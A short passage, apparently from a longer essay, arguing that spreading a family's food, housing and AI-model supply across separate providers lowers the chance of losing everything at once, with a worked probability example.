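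Dividing supply among several providers is safer than searching for a perfect one, but it doesn't remove the danger. Suppose a company supplies the family's food, a cooperative their home and a public agency their assistant, and each has a 10% chance of cutting the father off. If those chances are independent, he has a 27% chance of losing at least one of the three, compared with 10% if a single provider supplied them all. But his chance of losing all three falls from 10% to 0.1%. If the food company cuts him off, he still has a home and an assistant that can help him find another grocer.
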